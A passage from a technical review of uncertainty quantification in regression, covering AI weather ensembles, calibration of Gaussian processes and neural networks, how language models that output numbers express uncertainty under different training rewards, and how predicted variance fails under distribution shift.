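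Recent AI systems do well on this measure. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *FourCastNet 3*, report ratios approaching 1 for a 50-member ensemble, using two forecasts a day throughout 2020. The spread was slightly too large for the first 24 hours, then too small, and later about right. Rank histograms, which count how often the observed value is the lowest, second lowest and so on among the members, showed the same pattern. A flat histogram means the observation behaves like one more member. But the histogram, like the ratio, is an average over many forecasts. In a stable climate, members drawn at random from past weather for the same date would also give a flat histogram, without any information about which forecasts will be bad.

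Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, looked more closely at three other leading systems: GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS. They checked temperature and precipitation forecasts from 2022 to 2024 at each point of a global grid. In forecasts five days ahead, the systems' 90% intervals mostly contained fewer than 90% of the true values. For near-surface temperature, GenCast's coverage was better over the ocean than over land, while NeuralGCM's was better over land, differences that global averages don't show. Asch and colleagues warn that a system can have a good spread-skill ratio or CRPS and still be poorly calibrated.

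Some of the shortfall may come from the small number of members. Asch and colleagues estimated the ends of each interval by interpolating between members, and AIFS-ENS had only 25. Under the most common interpolation rule, its 90% interval runs from just above the second-lowest member to just below the second-highest. Even if the true value behaved like a 26th member, it would fall inside that interval only about 83% of the time. For NeuralGCM, with 51 members, the figure is about 87%.

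Coverage was worse when the observed value was above the 95th percentile of past values for that place and date. But choosing cases by their outcome makes even well-calibrated forecasts look bad. A forecaster who always gave the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of past weather would have 90% coverage overall in a stable climate, but 0% on days above the 95th percentile. The low coverage matters to people who need warning of extremes, but it is not by itself evidence of miscalibration.

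Asch and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which here widens or narrows them according to past misses. Average coverage then came very close to 90%, while the CRPS hardly changed. The CRPS changes little when interval widths are moderately wrong, so a system trained to minimise it can still produce intervals that are too narrow.

None of these measures shows whether the spread is larger on days with larger errors. The correlations for the older rainfall forecasts in the Brahmaputra basin are more informative.

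### Order, size and the parts of the variance

In engineering and chemistry, the order of the stated uncertainties was right more often than their size. One reason is that many faults, such as a badly chosen dropout rate, shrink or stretch every σ in a similar way, which leaves the order largely intact. The order becomes less accurate when the fault differs from one prediction to the next, as it did for the low-density structures in the ionic liquid and the two difficult crash designs. Rescaling can hide this kind of failure because it brings average coverage close to its target without making σ larger for the predictions where it is too small.

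Total variance can rank errors better than its epistemic part alone. The next table gives Spearman correlations from the two studies that report both.

| Data and model | Total | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| Airflow, Gaussian process | 0.726 | 0.612 |
| Crash, Gaussian process | 0.207 | −0.103 |
| Familiar molecules, accurate energies only | 0.377 | 0.338 |
| Familiar molecules, with pretraining | 0.500 | 0.492 |
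| Low-energy arrangements, accurate energies only | 0.315 | 0.255 |
| Low-energy arrangements, with pretraining | 0.457 | 0.449 |

All of these targets come from deterministic calculations, which give the same answer every time, so the learned "aleatoric" variance can only reflect the model's own mistakes. Leaving it out discards information about the error. With noisy data, we would expect the total variance to track error better anyway, because the observed error includes the noise. After pretraining, however, the total has no clear advantage, because the differences of 0.008 are smaller than the uncertainty across the five data splits.

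## Do language models that output numbers know when they are wrong?

When a language model writes numbers as tokens, the spread of repeated samples can serve as a measure of its uncertainty. This spread tends to be larger where the error is larger, even in models not trained to estimate uncertainty. But the spread is often much too small, and some kinds of further training remove most of it.

### How token probabilities become a predictive distribution

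In *OmniPred*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the method that Google later used for its Borg clusters. They trained a 200-million-parameter language model from scratch on records from Google Vizier, a service that engineers use to tune the settings of machine-learning models and other systems. The input is text giving the task's name and the chosen settings, such as the learning rate. The model predicts the measured result, such as an accuracy of 72.5%, as tokens for the sign, digits and exponent. During sampling, a filter allows only tokens that form a valid number.

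The training loss is the usual one for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability of each correct token, added up over the tokens. The probability of a whole number is the product of its token probabilities:

p(72.5) = p(+) · p(7 | +) · p(2 | +7) · p(5 | +72) · p(E-1 | +725).

The logarithm of this product is a sum, so the token loss is the NLL of the number. Because the NLL is a proper score, training favours a predicted spread that matches the real one, even though the loss has no variance term. But as with the Gaussian version, a model that memorises its training examples predicts distributions that are too narrow.

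Token probabilities can represent a distribution of almost any shape. Song and colleagues trained a model on synthetic functions whose sign they flipped at random, and its samples formed two groups, one for each sign. A mixture of Gaussian processes can also have two peaks, but someone has to choose the number of peaks in advance. Akhauri and colleagues found separate peaks in the Borg study even though every training input was unique and had only one outcome, so the model must have learned these distributions by combining examples with similar inputs.

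The spread also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. At a temperature of 1, the samples follow the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures make the samples more alike, and at zero the model always outputs the same number. A σ from a language model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

### What one wrong exponent does

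The token loss does not depend on numerical distance. Suppose the correct value is 72.5 and a model gives it a probability of 99%. The loss is 0.01 whether the remaining 1% goes to 72.6 or to 725, which differs from 72.5 only in the exponent token. But σ is 0.01 in the first case and 65 in the second.

Estimating σ from samples makes this worse. If the remaining 1% goes to 725, there is a 53% chance that all 64 samples are 72.5, which gives a σ of zero. If 725 appears once, σ jumps to 82 and the sample mean rises to 82.7, while the median stays at 72.5.

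Song and colleagues found that such outliers were frequent on realistic tasks, so they use the median as the prediction. On tasks from automated machine learning (AutoML), with 64 samples per prediction, the average error was 0.15 for the median, 0.22 for the most likely sample and 0.23 for the mean. These errors are fractions of the range of results within each tuning job. On synthetic functions, which the model had learned almost perfectly, all three methods had an error of 0.01.

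### Spread and error in OmniPred

Song and colleagues also tested whether the spread of the model's samples tracked its error, though they had not tuned the model for this. They calculated the correlation separately for each tuning job with at least ten test examples, then averaged over the jobs. The AutoML test covered 641 jobs. The synthetic test used randomly shifted versions of 24 standard mathematical functions with two to six inputs.

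| Model and prediction | Measure of uncertainty | AutoML, Pearson | AutoML, Spearman | Synthetic, Pearson | Synthetic, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Predicted σ | 0.254 | 0.307 | 0.018 | 0.048 |
| Language model, mean of samples | σ of the samples | 0.560 | 0.625 | 0.360 | 0.454 |
| Language model, median of samples | Standard error of the median | 0.525 | 0.539 | 0.360 | 0.380 |

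The language model did better on every measure. Its Pearson correlation of 0.560 on AutoML is also respectable in absolute terms. By the formula for σ and absolute error, a well-calibrated model with Gaussian errors would reach that correlation if the standard deviation of σ were about 59% of its mean. If it were only 20%, the same formula would give the Gaussian process's 0.254, so the Gaussian process's lower score does not prove that its variances were worse.

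The language model also had far more data than the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process learned only from the job it was predicting, and each synthetic job had about 30 examples, far fewer than the roughly one thousand that Pickering and Sapsis's Gaussian process needed. The language model had also learned from hundreds of thousands of other jobs. The comparison therefore reflects the benefit of learning from many related tasks at least as much as the benefit of sampling numbers from a language model.

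Outliers could account for part of the language model's correlation. In the example above, a single draw of 725 raises σ from 0 to 82 and the error of the mean from 0 to 10, although the model's probabilities have not changed. One outlier barely moves the median, so the results for the median provide a partial check. With the median, the Pearson correlation on AutoML was only slightly lower, at 0.525, so outliers probably explain little of the relationship. The check is only partial because it also replaces σ with the standard error, which estimates how much the median would vary between sets of samples, not how far the true value may be from it.

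Like any correlation, these leave open whether σ has the right size.

### The evidence from Google's clusters

The 60-million-parameter Borg model uses the same method to predict the efficiency of whole computer clusters. This efficiency is partly unpredictable because the scheduler makes some random choices and users' demand fluctuates.

The model also receives only part of the cluster's state. The records of how jobs performed on different machines average about 268,000 characters, but by default the model's input is limited to at most about 2,000 tokens. Akhauri and colleagues put the features they consider most important first, and they found that accuracy improved little beyond about 3,000 tokens. Any effect of the omitted records on efficiency should appear in the model's variance, as the effect of the missing hardware type did in the earlier example.

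The point predictions were accurate, with an average rank correlation of 0.9 between predicted and actual efficiency and a maximum of 0.99. As evidence about uncertainty, Akhauri and colleagues plot the variance of the model's distribution against the squared residual. They call the correlation "high" but give no coefficient.

Without a correlation coefficient, we can't tell how close the model is to one that predicts its error variance correctly. With Gaussian noise, even that model's correlation would be at most 0.58, so a "high" correlation might be 0.4 or 0.55. A few examples with very large residuals could also produce a high correlation by themselves.

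It is also unclear how much the sampled variance adds to a simpler rule. Some clusters were almost perfectly predictable and others were noisy, so giving each cluster a constant variance equal to its past mean squared error would already produce a positive correlation across clusters. A stronger test would compare the model's variance with this rule, or calculate the correlation within each cluster.

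The study's likelihood results are more informative about the distributions as a whole. For each cluster, Akhauri and colleagues measured how much the model improved the NLL over a distribution that ignores the input. On several noisy clusters, the model explained relatively little of the variation in efficiency but still improved the NLL considerably. This suggests that its distributions contained useful information beyond the point prediction, such as the positions of several peaks. But the NLL depends on accuracy, shape and spread together, so a better NLL doesn't establish that variance tracks error.

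### Why squared-error rewards remove the spread

Because the token loss ignores numerical distance, some researchers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model generates complete numbers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce numbers with high rewards. A common reward is the negative squared error.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, tested reinforcement learning on 100 regression datasets. The root mean squared error of the averaged prediction fell from 0.533 to 0.515, but the entropy of the output, which measures how varied the samples are, fell by more than half during training. They also measured how close the best of k samples came to the true value. Reinforcement learning improved the result with a single sample, but the original model did better with many samples because it covered more of the possible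 values. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes the distribution too sharp and harms the model's estimates of uncertainty.

A short calculation explains the loss of spread. Let the samples for one input have mean m and variance s², and let the target have mean μ and noise variance v. The expected squared error of a single sample is

(m − μ)² + s² + v.

Any spread in the samples adds to the expected error, so the best strategy is to output the same number every time, no matter how noisy the target is or how little the model knows about it.

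### A reward for the whole distribution

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, propose a Distribution-Aware Reward that scores all the samples for an input together. It uses the CRPS, the proper score that compares a whole distribution with the observed value. For K samples p₁ to p_K and a target y, the score is

CRPS = (1/K) Σₖ |pₖ − y| − (1/(2K²)) Σₖ Σₗ |pₖ − pₗ|.

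The first term is the average distance of the samples from the target. The second gives credit for distance between samples, so the model doesn't automatically gain by making them identical. The reward for the set is the negative CRPS. Chen and colleagues report that their samples moved closer to the target on most datasets, but their distance measure equals the first term alone, so it can't reveal a harmful loss of spread.

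Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each sample, not only for the set. Park and colleagues calculate each sample's reward by taking the reward for the full set and subtracting the reward for the set without that sample. In their example, the target is 5 and the samples are 3, 4 and 8.

| Samples in the set | Average distance from 5 | Credit for spread | Reward for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
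| 3, 4, 8 | 2.00 | 1.11 | −0.89 |
| 4, 8 | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3, 8 | 2.50 | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| 3, 4 | 1.50 | 0.25 | −1.25 |

Removing the sample 3 lowers the reward from −0.89 to −1.00, so that sample's reward is 0.11. The samples 4 and 8 each get 0.36. With squared error, the rewards for 3, 4 and 8 would be −4, −1 and −9.

The training algorithm compares each sample's reward with the average for the same input. Squared error would lead it to make 8 less likely. The new reward leads it to make 8 more likely, because 8 is the only sample above the target, and 3 less likely, because 3 adds little to a set that already contains 4.

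The new reward still favours distributions that are slightly too narrow. Its double sum includes each sample's distance from itself, which is zero. Park and colleagues show that this multiplies the expected credit for spread by (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of samples. They train with 12 samples, which makes the factor 11/12. For Gaussian noise, the expected reward is then highest when σ is about 15% smaller than its true value.

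The reward doesn't prevent memorisation either. Most training sets contain one observed value per input, and a model that can predict that value exactly gets the best possible CRPS, zero, by predicting it with no spread. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their reward has the same ideal solution as squared error when the target is deterministic, but argue that it helps during learning, while the model's predictions are still imperfect.

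### Better coverage, but narrow raw distributions

Park and colleagues tested the reward on a language model with 4 billion parameters, using three molecular properties and two properties of computer programs. *Regression Language Models for Code* (Akhauri, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced the programming tasks. In that study, a specialised model with 300 million parameters ranked programs more accurately than GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model, even when GPT-5's prompt contained about 50 solved examples.

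After recalibrating every method's variances in the same way, Park and colleagues measured how far the coverage of 90% intervals was from 90%. The average error over the five datasets was 0.15 after ordinary fine-tuning on tokens, 0.42 after reinforcement learning with squared error and 0.03 with the new reward. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so intervals that are too wide can have an error of at most 0.10. An average of 0.42 therefore means the intervals contained only about half of the true values.

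Recalibration probably failed for the squared-error reward because many distributions had collapsed. If all 32 samples for an input are the same number, σ is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor. The table gives the σ of the samples before recalibration. The errors, which differ little between methods, are mean absolute errors for programs and root mean squared errors for molecules.

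| Target | Error with the new reward | σ, token fine-tuning | σ, squared-error reward | σ, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time of GPU programs (ms) | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Peak memory of Python programs (bytes) | 29,100 | 2,070 | 0.002 | 303 |
| Solubility of molecules (log units) | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Hydration energy of molecules (kcal/mol) | 2.36 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
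| Lipophilicity of molecules (log units) | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

The new reward preserved more spread than squared error on all five targets, but less than token fine-tuning on four of them. Its σ was also smaller than the error on every target, by factors from about 2 for running time to almost 100 for memory (where a few very large errors may dominate the average). The good coverage therefore depends on recalibration. The new reward seems to improve how σ varies from one input to another, and recalibration can then scale σ. In a plot of σ against error, the new reward also gave the closest relationship of the three methods.

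Another result from the GPU programs supports the same conclusion. Park and colleagues counted how often a set of samples had values on both sides of the true running time. The new reward raised this share from 37.7% to 53.6%. If the true value behaved like one more sample, it would be the lowest or highest of 13 values with probability 2/13, so a set of 12 samples would have values on both sides of it about 85% of the time. Even with the new reward, the samples all fell on the same side of the true value far too often.

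The running times were also the only target for which token fine-tuning had a better CRPS than the new reward, 0.307 against 0.339. Park and colleagues attribute this to a small number of difficult programs, for which the new reward's narrower distributions were badly wrong. Without the worst 2% of examples, the new reward was slightly ahead. But those examples are among the most important for someone who relies on σ as a warning.

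The new reward did improve accuracy. The rank correlation between predicted and actual running times rose from 0.61 after token fine-tuning to 0.66, and the error in predicted hydration energy fell by 14%. Adding a bonus for variance to the squared-error reward did not reproduce the gain on running times, where the correlation was 0.59.

### Is the spread present before the first digit?

Drawing dozens of samples for every prediction takes a lot of computation. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, investigated whether the spread can be read from a model's internal activity before it generates any part of the number. They gave Llama-2-7B, an open language model, a series of numbers as text and drew 100 samples of its prediction for the next one. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict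 the quantiles of these samples from the activations of the model's last eight layers at the end of the input. (The 5% quantile, for example, is the value below which 5% of the samples fall.)

The probe is hard to train mainly because the numbers vary enormously in size, so errors on the largest would dominate an ordinary loss. It therefore predicts the order of magnitude separately from the value at that scale. On synthetic series, the probe's 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's samples, and its interquartile range closely tracked that of the samples. This suggests that much of the information about the spread is present before the model generates the first digit.

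But this coverage is measured against the model's own samples, not the true values. If all the samples lie between 9 and 11 and the true value is 20, a probe that predicts an interval from 9 to 11 still gets a perfect result. The probe reproduces the model's uncertainty, including any overconfidence. Piskorz and colleagues also compared point predictions with the true values. A probe trained to predict the mean had a mean squared error of 0.0562, almost the same as the 0.0555 for the mean of the actual samples, and was about as accurate as averaging 20 to 25 samples.

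A probe meant to predict error would need to be trained on observed outcomes, as was the variance model that Jordahn and colleagues fitted to a frozen network.

The probes were also less accurate on data unlike their training data. On real time series, 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's samples when the probe had trained on other series from the same datasets. Coverage fell to 82.1% on datasets absent from the probe's training and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on synthetic series. A probe can therefore add its own errors to any mismatch between the model's samples and the actual values.

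### Asking the model how confident it is

A language model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compared such statements with two other measures of uncertainty, using yes-or-no questions about future events from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. The error is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the model outputs and y is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

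The first measure was the confidence the model reported after its forecast, and the second was the variance of several sampled forecasts. Unlike sampled running times or efficiencies, each sampled forecast is already a probability. If the model answers 50% every time, the variance is zero, although the outcome is about as uncertain as it can be.

The third measure came from a separate calibrator, a language model with about a billion parameters. It reads the question and the original forecast, then outputs a distribution over the possible probabilities of the event. It builds this distribution as a mixture of Beta distributions, which are flexible distributions from 0 to 1. The mixture's mean is the corrected forecast, and Dai and colleagues use its variance as epistemic uncertainty.

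The calibrator can't learn this variance from yes-or-no outcomes. Beta distributions with parameters (30, 20) and (3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are 0.07 and 0.20, respectively. Both give the event a 60% chance, so a single outcome produces the same loss for both. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match human forecasts, using disagreement among forecasters on Metaculus and price movements over time on Polymarket.

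They tested the measures on 1,614 questions that closed between August 2025 and January 2026. The models' reported confidence had little consistent relationship with the Brier score. The sample variance did better, but it distinguished poorly between questions with high uncertainty. The calibrator's variance rose most consistently with the error. Dai and colleagues show these results as curves smoothed over 300 questions, without coefficients, so the curves show average trends but not how well the measures work for individual forecasts. The sample variance was also at a disadvantage because it came from ten forecasts per question for most models and only three for Claude Sonnet 4.

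The calibrator's success may owe much to its mean. If an event has probability m and the forecast is also m, the expected Brier score is m(1 − m). This is 0.24 for a forecast of 60% and 0.05 for one of 95%, so forecasts near 50% have larger errors even when they are perfectly honest. The variance of a Beta distribution with parameters α and β contains the same quantity:

variance = m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1).

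If α + β were the same for every question, the variance would rank the questions exactly as m(1 − m) does and add no information beyond the forecast. The mixture is more complicated, but its variance also tends to be smaller when the mean is close to 0 or 1. Using m(1 − m) as a fourth measure would show whether the calibrator had learned anything more about which forecasts are likely to be wrong.

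## What happens when inputs differ from the training data?

When inputs differ from the training data, a regressor's errors usually grow, but its σ may stay the same or even shrink. The training loss is a sum over training examples, so it doesn't directly constrain the variance a network outputs at inputs far from all of them.

### What sets the variance where there are no data

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLU), which make their output piecewise linear. Far enough from the data in any direction, the output follows a single straight line. If the network uses an exponential to keep its variance positive, the logarithm of the variance is linear there, so the variance grows or shrinks exponentially. With a slope of −1 per unit of distance, the variance shrinks by a factor of about 20 over three units, even if the errors there are growing. The slope depends on how the network happened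 to fit the edge of the data.

In the noisy-curve experiment by Detlefsen and colleagues, the two-output network predicted the mean poorly outside the training range, but its variance did not increase there. An ensemble helps only if its members extrapolate differently. If they all continue a trend in the same wrong direction, their disagreement does not reflect the error they share.

The variance of a Gaussian process does grow away from the data, and its kernel, the function that gives the correlation between the values at two inputs, determines how fast. For the common squared-exponential kernel and one noise-free observation at distance d, the predictive variance is

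s² (1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)),

where s² is the variance before seeing any data and ℓ is the length-scale, which sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. The variance is zero at the observation and approaches s² far away. If s² is 1, the variance at a distance of 1 is 0.63 for a length-scale of 1, but only 0.04 for a length-scale of 5.

The observed value does not appear in this formula. The variance grows by the same amount whether the true function stays flat or turns sharply upwards, so its growth reflects the kernel and may not match the error. Users normally fit s² and ℓ to the training data, which contain no information about how the function behaves elsewhere.

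Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, show that the choice of kernel can strongly affect a Gaussian process's coverage on shifted inputs. They trained Gaussian processes on data from a ship's gas turbine at speeds up to 21 knots and tested them at 24 to 27 knots. With a squared-exponential kernel, the 95% intervals contained every true value but were twice as wide as the target's whole range. Kernels that did better on held-out training data lowered coverage to 80%, with intervals still 1.39 times that range. On heating data from buildings with more glazing than any in training, the same change of kernel raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

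Detlefsen and colleagues gave a neural network similar behaviour by mixing its variance with a value η chosen in advance:

σ²(x) = (1 − w) σ²_network(x) + w η.

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as x gets farther from the nearest point in a set that represents the training data. This prevents the variance from collapsing far from those points, but the modeler still has to choose η without data from that region.

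### A gap in the training data

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues tested a controlled case in which the targets follow the curve 0.5 + cos(4πx) for x between 0 and 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. The training data have a gap between x = 0.35 and x = 0.65, but the test data do not. The curve peaks inside the gap, rising from 0.19 at both edges to 1.5 in the middle, so a network that joined the edges with a straight line would be wrong by up to 1.3.

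A deep ensemble of five networks had an average NLL of 36.4 on the test data, compared with −1.6 for the distribution that generated the data. The ensemble's σ rose somewhat in the gap in the training data, but not nearly enough to match its errors. If the ensemble was almost perfect on the 70% of test inputs outside the gap, its average NLL inside the gap was about 125, which corresponds to errors of around 16σ.

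The ensemble's AUSE was 0.60, close to the 0.55 of the generating distribution. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues take this as a sign that the ensemble identifies unfamiliar inputs almost as well as the generating distribution does. But the generating distribution has the same σ everywhere, so it can't identify any inputs as risky. By a rough calculation, the ensemble's AUSE would be about 0.1 if its σ ranked all inputs in the gap above all others, and 0.8 to 0.9 if the order were random. The ensemble's σ is therefore better than chance at identifying risky inputs, but far from reliable.

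### Images from other hospitals, cities and countries

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) builds a benchmark from eight image datasets, each with a single number to predict. Two datasets contain synthetic images, one for counting cells (from 1 to 200) and one for estimating a chair's angle (from 0 to 90°). Each of these two has a version without a shift and two versions whose training data lack some target values. For cells, the training counts are either only 50 to 150 or only those outside that range. For chairs, the training angles are either only 15 to 75° or only those outside 30 to 60°. The test data always cover the full range.

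The other six datasets contain real images:

- wealth of a region from satellite images, with different African countries in training and testing
- volume of the heart's left ventricle from ultrasound, with training images taken after the heart contracts, when the volume is small, and test images taken just before, when it is large
- size of a brain tumour in MRI scans, with a random split of the scans and therefore little shift
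- size of a skin lesion, with training images from Austria and test images from Australia
- area of cell nuclei in tissue samples, with test images from an institution absent from training
- area of buildings in aerial images, with training images from Austin and Chicago and test images from the Austrian region of West Tyrol

Gustafsson and colleagues trained five kinds of model, using 6,592 to 20,614 training images per dataset. The simplest gives every prediction an interval of the same width. The others are an ensemble of five single-output networks, a two-output network, a deep ensemble of five two-output networks, and quantile regression, in which a network predicts the two ends of the interval directly. Before testing, they adjusted every model's intervals to contain exactly 90% of the true values on held-out images from the training source. The table gives coverage on the test images,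 in percent.

| Test data | Constant width | Single-output ensemble | Two-output network | Deep ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, no shift | 91 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Cells, outer counts missing in training | 55 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 52 |
| Cells, middle counts missing | 64 | 68 | 66 | 71 | 64 |
| Chairs, no shift | 91 | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Chairs, outer angles missing | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
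| Chairs, middle angles missing | 66 | 75 | 69 | 73 | 70 |
| Regional wealth | 87 | 87 | 84 | 87 | 82 |
| Ventricle volume | 60 | 71 | 73 | 80 | 71 |
| Brain tumour | 89 | 88 | 87 | 87 | 88 |
| Skin lesion | 71 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 72 |
| Cell nuclei | 84 | 81 | 59 | 55 | 68 |
| Buildings | 64 | 77 | 70 | 81 | 76 |

Every model had almost exactly the intended coverage until the data shifted. All then became overconfident, often severely, and none reached 90% coverage on any of the real datasets. Intervals meant to contain 80% or 95% of the values showed the same pattern. Each time Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of test counts, coverage fell further.

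Average coverage on the synthetic images understates how badly the intervals failed on unfamiliar targets, because many test images had targets like those in the training data. Two thirds of the chair angles lie between 15 and 75°. If coverage in that range was 90%, the deep ensemble's intervals contained only about 5% of the angles outside it. The same calculation for the cell images gives about 27%.

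A σ that changes with the input usually helped, but not always. On cell nuclei images from the new institution, constant-width intervals contained 84% of the true values, while the deep ensemble's contained only 55%. The deep ensemble's intervals were wider on average on familiar images, so either its σ shrank on the new images or its predictions were worse there. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain the result.

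### Can unusual features serve as a warning?

Coverage shows that σ was too small, but σ might still have been largest on the unfamiliar images. To test this, Gustafsson and colleagues set a threshold that 5% of familiar images exceeded, and rejected every test image above it. When the middle cell counts were left out of training, half of the test images had those counts, yet the two-output network's variance exceeded the threshold for only 2.5% of all test images, a lower rate than on familiar data. Using disagreement within the deep ensemble instead led to 8.5% being rejected, but coverage among the remaining images was no higher than before rejection.

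They also tried a warning signal that does not use the predicted variance. Like Tan and colleagues, they fitted a Gaussian mixture to the network's features (its internal representations) of the training data and treated low density as a sign of an unusual image. The table shows the results when they rejected low-density images and kept the two-output network's intervals for the rest. The last column follows from the other three.

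| Test data | Rejected (%) | Coverage, all images (%) | Coverage, images kept (%) | Coverage, images rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, outer counts missing | 46 | 54 | 89 | 14 |
| Cells, middle counts missing | 51 | 66 | 89 | 44 |
| Chairs, outer angles missing | 34 | 62 | 90 | 9 |
| Chairs, middle angles missing | 35 | 69 | 91 | 29 |
| Regional wealth | 6 | 84 | 85 | 76 |
| Ventricle volume | 29 | 73 | 75 | 68 |
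| Brain tumour | 3 | 87 | 88 | 51 |
| Skin lesion | 15 | 80 | 82 | 66 |
| Cell nuclei | 9 | 59 | 60 | 52 |
| Buildings | 35 | 70 | 77 | 57 |

On synthetic images, the density worked almost perfectly. It rejected roughly the share of images with unfamiliar targets, and coverage among the rest returned to about 90%. It helped little on real images. For ventricle volume, it rejected 29% of the images, but the intervals for those it kept were nearly as unreliable as before. Rejecting images by a similar signal, distance to the ten nearest training images in feature space, lowered coverage on buildings from 70% to 65%.

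Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better model of the features' density. The features may also be part of the problem. No density model can separate badly predicted examples from ordinary ones if the two have almost the same features, as in the ionic liquid that Schäfer and colleagues studied.

### Do newer methods change the picture?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, predictions with a larger σ often still have larger errors when inputs differ from the training data, but σ remains an unreliable estimate of the size of those errors without data from the new conditions.

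Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Under a mild shift, with test inputs concentrated at one end of the training range, the deep ensemble's 95% intervals covered 91% of true values, down from 96% on familiar data. Coverage in each dataset's worst-covered subgroup, often the one furthest from most of the training data, averaged 81%. Under a severe shift, such as faster ships or hotter weather than any in training, the ensemble's coverage fell to 60%, compared with 65% for dropout and 70% for the Gaussian process.

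The ranking of predictions by uncertainty held up better. Under the severe shift, the deep ensemble's interval width and its absolute error had a median Spearman correlation of 0.65 across the datasets. One likely reason is that most of these shifts extend a single variable, such as speed, beyond its training range. Error and disagreement among the ensemble's members can then both grow with distance from the training data, but they don't necessarily do so for images from a new hospital.

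Uncertainty can fail to rise with error even when a simulation moves gradually away from the training data. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found this with neural network potentials for carbon in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*. They built ensembles of 100 networks in four ways, including dropout and different random starting points, and calculated properties outside the training data, such as the energy of a crystal as it is compressed or stretched. The uncertainty often levelled off or fell while the error grew. The networks' units output values between −1 and 1, which limits how high each predicted energy per atom can go and therefore how much the predictions can disagree. This could explain why the uncertainty levelled off while the error grew, since the true energy keeps rising under compression.

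Variance tracked error better in other potentials. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026) takes an ensemble trained on ice structures of up to 288 atoms and tests it on ice and liquid water structures of up to 1,728. The atom with the highest force variance in each structure was also the worst predicted and had the most unusual surroundings, even in water. For defects in metals, *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT* (2025) reports that an ensemble's spread followed the error in energy but was systematically too small for forces.

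More varied training data can help. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) used data on millions of inorganic structures to train models that estimate the uncertainty of existing potentials. They then applied these models to seven datasets on how strongly molecules stick to surfaces. Rank correlations between uncertainty and error reached 0.76 on some datasets but were negative on others. Three or four of the seven were negative with a smaller training set and an older potential, depending on the method, but only one was negative with a larger training set and a newer potential. Calibration stayed poor until they retrained the models on examples from the new datasets, which also made the remaining negative correlations positive.

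For drugs, researchers often test on molecules whose scaffold, or core structure, is absent from the training data. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) does this for an ensemble that predicts how compounds change gene activity. Across 42 million compound-gene pairs, σ and absolute error had a Pearson correlation of 0.33. When predictions were ranked by σ, its average rose from 0.12 in the lowest tenth to 0.51 in the highest. If σ rose evenly across the tenths in between, a perfectly calibrated model would reach a correlation of about 0.44, so 0.33 is a good result. However, the correlation may partly reflect that some genes are noisier than others, rather than that some compounds are less familiar to the model.

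Multiplying σ by a single factor then brought coverage at one σ to exactly 68%. The factor came from other compounds with unseen scaffolds, so the correction data had the same kind of shift as the test data. In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026), 90% intervals for lipophilicity contained 84.1% of the true values when the data used to adjust them had familiar scaffolds, and 90.4% when those data had unseen scaffolds.

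Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN train on a huge number of synthetic datasets, then take a new dataset as input and predict a distribution for each target without further training. In *TabPFN* (2025), the model's prediction intervals adapted to distance from the data, and it was better calibrated than a Gaussian process in synthetic extrapolation tests. But *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that its uncertainty depends on the process that generates its synthetic training data. Like a kernel, that process builds in assumptions about how functions behave beyond the data, though much richer ones.

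Some reported successes come from tests on artificial shifts. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* reports that adding random noise to the inputs clearly lowered confidence on six datasets. Noise moves inputs away from the training data in an easily detected way, and the feature density results show that success on artificial shifts may not carry over to real ones.

### When the relation between input and target changes

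All these methods detect unusual inputs. But a shift can also change which target values go with an input while the inputs look the same. A regressor gives the same mean and variance for a given input before and after such a shift, so neither its variance nor any other function of the input alone can reveal the change.

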